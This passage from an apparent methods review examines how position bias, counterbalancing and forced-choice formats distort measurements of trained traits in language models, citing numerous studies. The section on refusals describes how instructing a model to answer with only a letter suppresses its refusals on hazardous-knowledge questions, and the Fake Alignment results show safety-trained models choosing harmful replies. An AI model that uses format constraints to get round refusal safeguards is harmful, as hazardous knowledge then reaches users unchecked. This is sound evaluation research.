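| Hidden effect | 0 → 0.5 | 4 → 4 | 50% → 51% | 50% → 62% |
| Created effect | 0.5 → 0.5 | 4 → 0 | 51% → 62% | 62% → 62% |
| Wrong direction | 0.5 → 1 | 1 → 4 | 60% → 52% | 62% → 73% |

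In the last case, training doubles the trait's log-odds, but the counterbalanced probability falls because the bias has also grown. In this model, the mean probability is above 50% whenever $t$ is positive and below 50% whenever $t$ is negative, so it shows the direction of a preference but not its strength.

This matters for the best-known result on counterbalanced surveys, in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey and recorded the rescaled probabilities of the answer letters. In the original order, the answers differed greatly between models. After averaging the probabilities over the possible orders, the researchers found that base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gave close to uniform answers regardless of the question or model size. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question,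 but their answers were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even GPT-4, which matched the population best, gave only 6 of 25 answers that were closer to the census figures than to an even split.

The result is strong evidence that differences seen with the original order mostly came from bias, but weaker evidence that the models had no preferences. A strong enough bias would pull an average of probabilities towards an equal split even if $t$ were well above zero. Zheng and colleagues also found that averaging probabilities over different orders made the distributions much flatter. They suggested that the average works like a panel of models each given a different order, and that the flatter distributions reflect more moderate confidence.

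Zheng and colleagues used averages of logarithms in PriDe, their method for correcting the bias. It assumes that a letter's probability is proportional to the model's prior preference for the letter multiplied by its preference for the option's content:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option})$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the additive model above. The researcher picks a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and rotates the options so that each one appears once under every letter. Every option then contributes equally to each letter's average log-probability, so the averages differ only because of the letters' priors. The researcher asks every other question once, divides each letter's probability by its average prior, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two options, the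 average log-odds of A against B is $b$. The prior also includes position bias, because the letters stay in alphabetical order.

PriDe takes much less computation than asking every question in every order. Rotation requires more queries as the number of options grows, and a four-option question has 24 possible orders. But correcting the first-token probabilities does not help much if they are a poor guide to the model's actual answer. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues compared PriDe with written answers from four older models. For the two models whose first-token and written answers differed on more than half of the questions, the written answers were less biased than the corrected probabilities.

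Averaging log-odds is also difficult when the researcher can only sample letters. In the example with $t = 0.5$ and $b = 4$, if the researcher draws 20 answers in each order, there is a 44% chance that all 40 will be A. The estimated log-odds would then be infinite in one order and minus infinite in the other, so their average would be undefined. Adding a small number to each count would give a finite average, but the estimate of $t$ would be zero. An even split after counterbalancing therefore does not rule out a mild trait, even when the model chose the same letter every time.

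### When the additive model fails

The additive model has two unknowns, $t$ and $b$, and the two orders produce only two numbers, so the model fits any pair of results perfectly. Ordinary counterbalancing therefore cannot test it. Using all four layouts makes a test possible, because they produce four numbers for three unknowns. The log-odds in layouts 1 and 2 should add up to $2t$, and so should those in layouts 3 and 4. If the two sums differ by more than the noise, the effects are not additive.

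The statistical model can fail if the size of the bias depends on which option benefits from it. A description of a coin flip might make a sure 40 dollars look dull when the flip comes first, but have less influence when the language model has already read about the sure money. Suppose first place adds 4 to the log-odds of the coin flip, but only 2 to those of the sure money. With $t = 0.5$, the log-odds of the flip are 4.5 when it comes first and −1.5 when it comes second. Their average is 1.5, so counterbalancing has removed part of the order effect and added the rest to the estimate of the trait. PriDe excludes this case by assuming that the preference for content is the same in every order.

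A second failure occurs if a model ignores the options on some draws and decides between them on others. Suppose it answers A regardless of content on 80% of draws, and on the other 20% it chooses the trait option nine times out of ten. The trait option gets 98% when it is A and 18% when it is B. The mean probability is 58%, and the mean log-odds correspond to 77%. Both are below the 90% rate on the draws where the model considers the options. In this case, the right calculation is to divide the lower probability, 0.18, by the share of draws on which the model considers the options, 0.20. But the 98% and 18% are also compatible with the additive model, so the researcher needs other evidence, such as whether the model wrote any reasoning before its answer.

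### When fine-tuning changes the bias

Training can change a model's bias towards a letter, and subtracting the starting model's score does not remove a bias that has changed. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 on questions from a US law exam. Before training, Llama 2 chose C more often than the other letters, and Llama 3 favoured C and D. Llama 2's preference for C almost disappeared after about 75 to 125 training examples, and Llama 3's preference for D also shrank. The study attributes the improvement to the models learning the task, not to copying the distribution of correct letters.

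This training shows that researchers should not assume the bias stays constant. However, it used multiple-choice questions and aimed to teach legal knowledge, so it does not show how much the bias moves when researchers train a taste for risk on free text. Even examples in the prompt can change the bias. Zheng and colleagues found that the 30-billion-parameter Llama model was biased against C without examples but towards it when the prompt included five.

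A researcher who uses PriDe to study fine-tuning should therefore estimate the letter prior separately for the starting model, the trait-trained model and the control fine-tune. If the researcher reuses the starting model's prior, any change in $b$ will look like a change in the trait. Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the prior again when the subject of the questions changes, although they found that a prior from one subject usually works reasonably well on another.

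### Position lock in tests of values

Position lock means that a model gives the same letter in both orders of the options, so their content does not decide its answer. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) showed in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* how counterbalancing can make position lock look like a balanced view. They tested nine models from five companies and had not trained any of the models to have a trait.

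The researchers wrote 18 dilemmas without a right answer, such as loyalty against fairness or candour against care. They asked them in Korean and told the models to answer with a single letter. For each model and dilemma they collected 40 answers, 20 with each assignment of the letters, and calculated the share $P$ that favoured the value they had designated as the first. They then summarised a model's answers in a concentration index, the average over the 18 dilemmas of

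$$2 \times |P - 0.5|$$

The index is 1 if the model always chooses the same side of each dilemma, and 0 if it splits its answers evenly on all of them. Researchers often read a low index as a sign that a model has no firm view. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times in each order. It therefore chose opposite values in the two orders, so $P$ was exactly 0.5 and the dilemma added nothing to the index. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places, and its $P$ on the same dilemma was 0.93.

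Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the model's most frequent letter was the same in both orders. The three models with the lowest concentration had the most locked dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a concentration index of 0.06 and was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus 4.8 had 0.34 and was locked on 11, and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.48 and was locked on 9. The other six models had indices between 0.77 and 0.95, and each was locked on at most four.

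Across the nine models, the correlation between the index and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986. Won and colleagues warn against treating this as a discovery, because both measures come from the same answers and a locked dilemma almost always has a $P$ close to 0.5. The index can therefore hardly exceed one minus the locked share. The correlation stayed between −0.966 and −0.995 when they left out individual models or whole companies, as expected when the definitions largely guarantee the relationship.

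Their calculation of chance lock is more useful for judging a single model. An indifferent model without any bias, answering at random, has a 41.2% chance of giving mostly A in 20 draws, the same chance of giving mostly B and a 17.6% chance of a tie. The probability that the same letter wins in both orders is

$$2 \times 0.412^2 \approx 0.339$$

An indifferent model would look locked on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas by chance. DeepSeek looked locked on all 18, which is far above that number. Opus looked locked on 11, which would be unlikely for an indifferent model (a probability of about 0.017). Sonnet looked locked on 9, which is not clearly above chance (a probability of about 0.12), so the researchers call its case undetermined.

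#### The same models through other access paths

Won and colleagues then tested whether the low scores came from the models or from the software used to access them. They had first run Opus and Sonnet through Anthropic's subscription command-line client. They repeated the test through Anthropic's API, first without reasoning and then with reasoning allowed at maximum effort. DeepSeek had originally run through a client that left it little room to reason. It has no result for the API without reasoning, because its API returned empty answers when it had no room to reason.

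| Model | Measure | Original client | API without reasoning | API with reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Concentration index | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Opus 4.8 | Share of dilemmas locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 5 | Concentration index | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Sonnet 5 | Share of dilemmas locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Concentration index | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
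| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Share of dilemmas locked | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |

The change in DeepSeek is too large for chance lock to explain. With the original client, it chose B in 95% of its answers, yet the index alone would have made it look almost perfectly neutral. For Opus, the locked share of 0.39 through the API is already close to the 0.339 that an indifferent model would produce. The locked share also depends on how the researchers treat ties. Counting ties as locked would have raised Opus's last two shares to 0.44 and 0.28.

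Opus's index rose between two conditions without reasoning, so reasoning does not explain the rise. Allowing reasoning reduced the lock further but did not raise the index. Even at maximum effort, Opus reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers, and it never reasoned on nine of the 18 dilemmas. Its results may therefore mix draws with and without reasoning, a kind of mixture the additive model cannot describe.

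To find out which part of the client changed the answers, Won and colleagues added a typical system prompt for an AI agent to the API requests. The prompt changed $P$ by an average of 0.17 for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet, but it did not reproduce the answers from the command-line client. Opus also stopped refusing to choose, which it had done in about a tenth of its API answers without the prompt. The exact cause of the client's effect is unknown.

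The effect also depended on the client and the language. GPT-5.5 gave nearly the same answers through its usual client and the API, with an average change in $P$ of 0.008, but a third client changed $P$ by about 0.25. When the researchers translated the dilemmas into English and used the API, Opus's index rose from 0.66 to 0.82. In English, Claude Opus 5 had an index above 0.92 and at most one locked dilemma at every level of reasoning effort, including two levels at which it never reasoned. In Korean, with reasoning allowed, it was locked on three dilemmas. Won and colleagues take this as a sign that lock persists in later models. But an indifferent model would be expected to lock on six, so the three locks could also come from a few evenly balanced dilemmas.

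A program that extracts letters from the replies can produce a false lock. On one dilemma, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 replies were refusals or hedges, such as saying it could not reduce the choice to A or B. The first version of the researchers' program picked a letter out of these replies and counted the dilemma as locked. When the researchers accepted only replies that began with A or B, the lock disappeared.

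Won and colleagues claim that a low index cannot be interpreted without the locked share. They do not regard the results with reasoning as the models' true values. They found comparisons of direction more reliable, because a fully locked model has a $P$ of 0.5 and cannot appear to take the opposite side from another model. Even when they required both models to be at least 0.1 from an even split, GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 took opposite sides on ten dilemmas.

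The study has no layout that separates the letter from its position, so DeepSeek's preference for B could be a preference for the second option. The study also relies on sampled letters, which can miss a mild preference. The calculation with 40 identical answers shows that a locked model can still have one, and token probabilities would reveal it. If a model trained to prefer risk locked onto one letter, the sampled letters would have failed to measure the trait, and the result would not show that the training had failed.

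### Discarding answers that change with the order

Instead of averaging, some researchers keep only the pairs in which the model chooses the same content in both orders. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, in one of their tests of whether five ordinary models rank countries differently depending on what they are writing, such as a news article or a Reddit post. About 80% of the answers were consistent across both orders. Among these, the models' choices still differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons between two writing tasks. Discarding the inconsistent answers was appropriate because the researchers wanted a cautious test of whether the task mattered and did not need an unbiased estimate of how strongly a model preferred each country.

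For measuring a trait, discarding has a less obvious effect. Suppose the researcher asks one question many times, each time drawing one answer in each order. Under the additive model, the odds that a consistent pair favours the trait option are the product of the odds in the two orders:

$$e^{t+b} \times e^{t-b} = e^{2t}$$

Among the consistent pairs, the bias cancels but the trait's log-odds double. With $t = 0.5$, the trait option wins 73% of these pairs, compared with 62% of the answers from a model without bias. Halving the log-odds would correct this exaggeration for a single question. With $b = 4$, only 4% of the pairs are consistent, so the estimate also uses very little data. Consistency doesn't prove a preference either, because an indifferent model without bias would give consistent pairs half the time.

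The selection is harder to correct across many questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions about risk and the model always gives its likeliest answer. It strongly prefers the risky option on 20 questions ($t = 3$) and mildly prefers the safe one on the other 80 ($t = -1$). If the bias is $b = 2$, it outweighs the mild preferences, so the model gives the same letter in both orders on those 80 questions. Discarding them leaves only the 20 questions on which the model chooses the risky option, although it prefers the safe option on most of the test. Won and colleagues recognise this limit. They report that Opus had an index of 0.62 on the seven dilemmas without lock, compared with 0.34 overall, but they present the higher figure only as a description of those seven dilemmas.

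Fine-tuning makes this selection more misleading because it can change which questions are kept. If training lowers $b$ from 2 to 0.5 and leaves every preference as it was, all 100 questions become consistent, and the share of risky answers among the kept questions falls from 100% to 20%. This would wrongly look like a large move towards caution. Keeping only the questions that are consistent in both models avoids this mistake but can hide a real effect. Suppose $b$ stays at 2 and training turns the 80 mild preferences for safety into mild preferences for risk, from $t = -1$ to $t = 1$. Those 80 questions remain inconsistent, and the 20 that are kept show no change. The mean log-odds over all 100 questions, averaged over both orders, would rise from −0.2 to 1.4.

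## Does having to choose change what a model says?

Requiring a choice can change a model's answer, because a model that would have declined, hedged or suggested something else has to give a letter instead. Option masking and counterbalancing, by contrast, concern how researchers score the answers. A forced-choice prompt usually lists the options, tells the model to pick one and tells it to write nothing else, and studies that compare this format with free text often remove all three at once. The evidence in this section comes from ordinary models, not models trained to have a trait.

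### Political opinions with and without the demand

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test, which dates from early 2024 and used models that are now old. The researchers used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree" for each one. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave this questionnaire to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

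Röttger and colleagues first removed the demand to choose an answer but left the four answers in the prompt. None of their ten models then gave a valid answer to every proposition. Mistral 7B v0.1 came closest, with valid answers to 75.8%. Llama 2 7B managed 6.5%, and Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers. Of 100 invalid replies that the researchers read, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63% argued both sides, but only 6% were refusals. The replies were too varied for a longer list of options to capture.

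Next, the researchers put the demand back in four increasingly forceful versions. The two strongest added invented consequences, such as the user losing their job. The two GPT-3.5 models now gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, while both GPT-4 models still gave few or none. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but not when the prompt added the consequences. In this step the researchers measured only how often the models complied, so the results do not show whether a more forceful demand changes which side a model takes.

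The third step tested the wording of the question. The researchers took the two most compliant models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and one version of GPT-3.5, and rephrased the opening in ten ways, for instance by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Both models always scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but their answers to individual propositions were much less stable. Mistral agreed under some wordings and disagreed under others on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23.

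Finally, the researchers removed the list of answers and asked the same two models to write something, such as a blog post, about each proposition. GPT-4 judged whether each text agreed with the proposition, disagreed or did neither, and its judgments matched human labels on at least 99% of a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions in most of the multiple-choice prompts but disagreed with them in most of the writing prompts. Mistral did the same on 23 propositions, and neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition.

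That gap is large, at roughly a third of the test, but having to choose may not be the cause. The writing prompts also required a clear stance, so the last step compares a questionnaire with an essay when the model has to take a side in both. The direction of the gap is also hard to interpret. Most of the changes moved the models to the right on the economic scale and towards the libertarian end of the social scale. But every reversal was from agreement to disagreement, so a tendency to agree with questionnaire statements, or to disagree in essays, could produce the same pattern. In a test of risk attitudes, such a tendency would make a model's essays look more cautious than its questionnaire answers if the statements praised gambling, and more daring if they praised safety.

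### Values in choices and in written answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison with newer models. It put the same 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open-weight models. Each model rated suggested responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own answer without seeing any suggestions. Automatic scorers then estimated how far each response supported ten basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security and self-direction.

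For the 17 configurations with complete data, the researchers ranked the ten values by how strongly each model supported them in each format. The median correlation between the ranking from choices and the ranking from written answers was 0.50, compared with 0.73 between ratings and choices. Across the models, self-direction and conformity ranked highest in the choices, while benevolence and security ranked highest in the written answers.

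Part of this gap may come from the scoring. The main scorer found no value in nearly half of the written answers, and no configuration met the study's standard for usable scores in all four collections of situations. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown whether a model has one set of values across formats or several.

In another test, which needed no scorer, they showed each model its own written answer beside one of the suggested responses and asked it to choose, again in both orders. A comparison counted as 1 if the model picked its own answer both times, −1 if it picked the suggested response both times, and 0 if the order changed its choice. All 17 configurations that met the reporting criteria preferred their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. A score of 0.79 means the model picked its own answer in both orders in at least 79% of comparisons. The original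 options therefore usually left out an answer that the model would choose over them. Some of this may be a preference for the model's own wording, since models often chose their own answer even when its values differed from those in their earlier choices.

*Mind the Gap* cites a similar shift found in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, the 2025 paper by Andy Liu and colleagues that introduced the ConflictScope test. Models moved from "protective" towards "personal" values when they no longer had to choose between two options.

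Other findings seem to disagree about what forced choice does. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, review four of them:

- Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that survey answers drifted towards an even split once they had corrected for order and labels.
- Kabir and colleagues found stronger effects of cultural alignment after removing the fixed options.
- Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open questions.
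- In spot checks for CDEval, a benchmark of cultural values, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 were balanced and favoured neither side.

Didenko and colleagues treat the first two as evidence for opposite effects, but both could occur if fixed options weaken a pattern that free text shows more clearly. The near-even survey answers may also be partly due to averaging probabilities instead of log-odds. The CDEval result does suggest the opposite, because a two-option test would have assigned a side to answers that had none, though six answers are very few. These studies also measured different things, so a model could hedge in most of its free text, express a clear cultural pattern in the rest, and still give similar answers to many questions in both formats.

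*GYROval* keeps the forced choice. It gives 20 models short scenarios with two legitimate courses of action and scores each model by how often it picks the option that favours a given value, such as personal autonomy. Didenko and colleagues concede that such scores are not meaningful in isolation, since a change of role, topic or language can shift them by more than 20% of the scale, but they argue that the models' ranking stays fairly stable. If that held generally, a forced choice could still show whether a fine-tuned model is more daring than its starting model, even if neither score were accurate.

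The study did not collect free text, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold in free-text answers. The main run also kept the options in a fixed order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify automatically, the option that counted towards the score came second. A model that favoured second options would score higher in every role, topic and language, so a position bias could also produce a stable ranking. A pilot found no substantial order effects, but the records do not include its sample size or the models it used.

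### Choosing a suitable reply and writing one

A model can look better when it chooses from a list of options than when it writes its own answer. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested whether assistants know when to set aside a preference that a user mentioned earlier. They wrote 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same user request and remembered preference, but the preference should guide the answer in only one.

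In one example, a user at a market stall wants advice on what to order, and the assistant remembers that the user only drinks hand-poured single-origin coffee. In the first situation the user can afford it, but in the second the user's wristband has only enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. When Claude Opus 5 had to choose from four replies, it picked the hand-poured coffee in the first situation and the urn coffee in the second. When it had to write the reply itself, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

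All eight models in the study did this often, and the table shows four of them. "Right in both" means the model followed the preference only where it fitted. For written replies, it also means both replies dealt properly with the request.

| Model | Right in both, choosing a reply | Right in both, writing a reply | Followed the preference in both, writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
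| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Lu and colleagues warn that the first two columns are not directly comparable, because written replies have to meet more conditions and are judged by a language model. A fairer comparison uses only the pairs in which a model had chosen correctly in both situations. In those pairs, the models still followed the preference in both written replies 71.8% to 92.2% of the time. A test that offered a list of answers would have missed most of the tendency to overuse a remembered preference.

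Lu and colleagues suggest that the candidate replies help because one of them makes it explicit that the model can set the preference aside. If so, the choice shows which reply a model recognises as suitable, which is closer to knowledge than to a disposition. A stricter instruction about when to use preferences reduced the problem, but GPT-6 Astra still followed the preference in both written replies in 54.0% of pairs.

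The study does not show how forcing a choice affects hedging, because Lu and colleagues dropped every pair in which a written reply offered both a preference-based and a generic suggestion without settling on one. Together with invalid outputs, these exclusions removed 6% to 18% of pairs, depending on the model.

### Refusals that disappear when the model has to give a letter

The clearest evidence that having to choose changes what a model says comes from questions that models sometimes decline to answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a published set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge. They asked the questions in the original format and again without the options, slightly rewording any that referred to the list.

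In the open format, Llama gave ten replies per question and Qwen gave eight, and a reply counted as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase. About 10% of Llama's replies and 1.3% of Qwen's were refusals. In the multiple-choice format, the most likely next token was almost always one of the four answer letters, even on questions that Llama had declined in most of its open replies. The models were also about as accurate on questions they tended to decline in the open format as on the others. For these models, the multiple-choice score measures what they know and gives almost no information about how often they would decline.

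Epifantsev and colleagues tested which part of the format was responsible, using 154 questions that Llama usually declined in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. They measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", which was the first token of 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. The probability was about 0.5 when the prompt contained the question and options but no instruction about the format. Telling the model that it was answering a multiple-choice question left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52, but adding an instruction to answer with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05. Three wordings of the instruction gave similar results, and Qwen showed the same pattern.

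The instruction to reply with a letter therefore stopped Llama from declining, while the list of options alone did not. This result is more precise than those from the comparisons of opinions and values. It is partly expected, since a model that follows the instruction cannot begin with "I". But a model can also ignore the instruction, as GPT-4 did on most of the political propositions and Claude Haiku 4.5 did on one of the Korean dilemmas. How much a forced choice hides therefore depends on how strictly the model follows formatting instructions.

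#### What happens inside the models

Epifantsev and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They used the tuned lens, a method that estimates, after each of the layers a model uses to process text, which token the model would produce if it stopped there. In the multiple-choice format, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. It rose at the same layers whether or not the model usually declined the question in open form. In the open format, the probability of the first token of a refusal rose gradually, from layer 11 to 25 in Llama and from layer 16 to 35 in Qwen. In the multiple-choice format, the probability of that token stayed near zero throughout.

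A second measurement used the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that separates prompts a model declines from prompts it answers. For open questions that Llama usually declined, the similarity between its layer 11 activity and this pattern was 0.11 to 0.12. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was about 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Qwen's similarity was also lower in multiple-choice form, but the effect was much weaker and based on only 67 questions.

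These measurements are correlations, so the researchers tested for a causal effect by switching off the ten attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions Llama usually declined in open form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off ten randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. But the intervention restored only a small part of the refusals, far fewer than leaving out the instruction did. In Qwen, refusals did not return at all, so the causal evidence comes from a single small model.

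### Declining, hedging and third courses

A forced choice can completely miss a trait that affects when a model declines to answer, how often it hedges or what alternatives it proposes. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to ask about a person's savings before recommending either a sure 40 dollars or a coin flip. Its free-text answers become more cautious, but when it has to reply with a letter, it may pick the coin flip just as often as before.

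The option mass would not reveal the problem, because the model follows the instruction to give a letter both before and after training. Only a prompt without that instruction can reveal it.

Models may often choose a third course when one is offered. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a compromise and an alternative that reframed the problem to each of 307 two-option moral dilemmas, then compared the choices of 15 models with those of human participants. On average, the models chose an added option 41.0% of the time when people had written the added options and 82.0% of the time when GPT-5 had written them. The human participants chose one about equally often in both cases (60.4% and 62.2%).

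The choices also expressed different values once the added options were available. In dilemmas where the model advises a person, the share of GPT-5's choices that expressed wisdom rose by 8.4 percentage points, and the share that expressed freedom fell by 7.1.

Adding a compromise to the list can therefore skew the result, because how often a model chooses it may depend heavily on its wording. Choi and colleagues do not claim that authorship caused the gap between 41% and 82%, since the two groups of added options belonged to different dilemmas. In free text, the model has to come up with the third course itself, as it would when answering a user.

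*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) measured altruism with scenarios such as whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. A pilot offered a selfish, a balanced and an altruistic option, and every model chose the balanced one every time, so the results showed no differences between models. The researchers then removed the balanced option and asked for a single letter, partly to stop the models from explaining their choices away. The new test could distinguish between the models, but its scores describe what they choose when the answer they had always given is unavailable. A user asking for advice about a Saturday would not rule out that answer.

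Hedging is less common on some other questions. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave three small models survey questions in several formats, with 3,160 samples per model. When the models answered without reasoning, the researchers classed 123 of Gemma 12B's open-ended answers as refused, a category that included neutral positions, along with 116 of Mistral 7B's and 41 of Llama 8B's. With reasoning, these counts fell to 69, 44 and 10. Because such answers were rare, a forced choice could hide few of them. Even so, when Mistral took a neutral position on a two-point scale, it sometimes gave a number that was not on the scale.

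### Does a forced choice reveal a hidden leaning?

Defenders of forced choice can reply that the hedging is the artefact. Developers train chat models to sound balanced, so a model's free text may conceal a leaning. Some of the earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed described their forceful prompts as a way to let a model show its inherent biases. Röttger and colleagues object that a side the model takes only under pressure does not justify conclusions about the model. This is too strong as a general rule, because a choice made under pressure can still be consistent and predict other behaviour, and experiments can test whether it does.

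There is some evidence that models lean the same way across fixed-answer formats. In *STONIC*, the ratings that models gave to single responses predicted which response they later chose from a pair, which would not happen if the choices were arbitrary. The median configuration chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, and the result passed all of the study's checks for ten configurations. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, models' definite answers favoured the same side whether or not they could skip the question. Neither result shows that the leaning affects what models write, because both compare one fixed-answer format with another.

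*Mind the Gap* provides evidence for both sides. It first asked models which value they ranked higher in pairs drawn from 16 values, then which of two actions they would choose in 3,000 dilemmas that set these values against each other. When both parts forced a choice, how well the value rankings from the two parts agreed varied widely between models. When models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the first part only, agreement rose markedly, from a correlation of about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. The preferences models stated when they were free not to choose therefore matched their forced choices in the dilemmas quite well, which suggests that those choices were not just noise.

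When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. The models may have had no firm ranking until the forced choices created one. Or they may have had a real leaning but given too few definite answers for a reliable ranking. The study left neutral answers out of the rankings, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

A preference that a model shows only when forced to choose is best treated as a conditional disposition, a tendency to pick one side if it has to pick. Whether that matters depends on how people use the model. An agent that manages a portfolio has to buy, sell or hold, so a forced choice about risk resembles its actual task. A chat assistant discussing the same investment can ask questions, describe both sides or advise against deciding today. If it does so in nearly every conversation, the option it picks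 when it must answer with one letter is a poor guide to the advice users receive.

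## Does a trait trained in one answer format show up in another?

A trait trained in one answer format can show up in another, but the effect is often weaker. In one experiment, models trained to be cautious often gambled everything when they had to answer without a list of options. All the studies in this section trained the models they tested, though one taught knowledge instead of a disposition. Training and testing can each use choices or prose, giving four combinations.

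### Trained on choices, tested on choices

Using the same format for training and testing gives a trait its best chance to appear. It can't show whether the model has acquired a disposition or only a way of answering one kind of question. Dhoot and colleagues trained three versions of each model on choices, to compare them with the versions they had trained on a character description. They followed a method by Kristina Zhang and colleagues, which uses low-stakes bets with listed options:

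- One version learned from 1,000 worked answers.
- Another learned from 600 pairs of answers, each with a cautious answer marked as better than the one with the highest average winnings.
- A third learned from worked answers again, but in 300 of the 1,000 questions two or three options were equally good.

"Cautious" had an exact meaning here. The target was an agent that values a change of $x$ dollars in its wealth at

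$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

A coin flip between 100 dollars and nothing has an average value of $-(0.5\,e^{-1} + 0.5) \approx -0.684$, the same as about 38 dollars for certain, so this agent would take the flip over a sure 37 dollars but not over a sure 39. One set of test questions also includes options that a far more risk-averse agent would prefer to the right one, so a model that had become too cautious would do badly on it.

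The character-trained models saw no lists of options in their training prompts, but they were competitive with the versions trained on choices on the main sets of bets with listed options. From these scores alone, a researcher could hardly tell which models had trained on choices and which on prose.

### Trained on choices, tested in prose

The two kinds of model behaved differently from each other once Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the bets. The new formats put the decision inside a larger task, had the model act through a software tool, replaced the numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or removed the options and let the model divide a budget freely.

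For the two Qwen models, the versions trained on choices took the cautious action in 46% to 57% of cases, averaged over the four formats, while the best character-trained versions did so in 90% and 95%. For the two Gemma models, the versions trained on choices matched or outperformed the best character-trained version.

In the budget task, the versions trained on choices often reused the answer template from their training and put the whole budget into the gamble. They had been trained to pick one of the listed options, which may explain why they didn't split the money, but it doesn't explain why models trained to be cautious picked the gamble.

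The contrast on the Qwen models is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers compared the best of twelve character-trained versions with only three trained on choices, using 64 to 70 questions per format. The percentages also don't measure change from the starting model. Only the budget task removes the list entirely, so the averages combine several changes of format.

Other research has found that a trait trained through choices can also appear in how a model describes itself. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risk-seeking decisions, and the models called themselves risk-seeking when asked about choosing between two lotteries. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes both this study and a follow-up, in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using a randomly chosen weight for each feature of an option.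 The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and training them on such reports made the reports more accurate.

A third experiment, by Wang and colleagues, suggests why a trait trained in one format can show up in another. The researchers trained the model to seek risk by adjusting only a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity. The model still described itself as risk-seeking. A single internal change can therefore affect both how the model chooses between lotteries and how it describes itself.

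These results concern self-description, a narrow kind of free text. The question mentions lotteries and can be answered in one or two words. To give advice on somebody's savings, the model would have to apply the trait without that kind of cue. The budget task shows that this can fail even when training on choices works well in the choice format.

### Trained on prose, tested by choices

An early test found almost no transfer from open questions to forced choice. In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that invite harmful answers, such as how to pass a drug test while still using drugs. They paired each question with a safe reply and a harmful one, so they could ask it openly or have a model choose between the two replies. They then fine-tuned two chat models, ChatGLM2 and MOSS, to answer the open questions with the safe replies.

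| Model | Readout | Safe before training | Safe after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 | Free text | 85.3% | 100% |
| ChatGLM2 | Choice | 17.3% | 29.3% |
| MOSS | Free text | 94.7% | 100% |
| MOSS | Choice | 10.7% | 6.7% |

The percentages fit a test of 75 questions, in which ChatGLM2 would have gone from 13 safe choices to 22 and MOSS from 8 to 5. The models mostly failed to choose the safe reply from the list, even though they had just learned to write that text.

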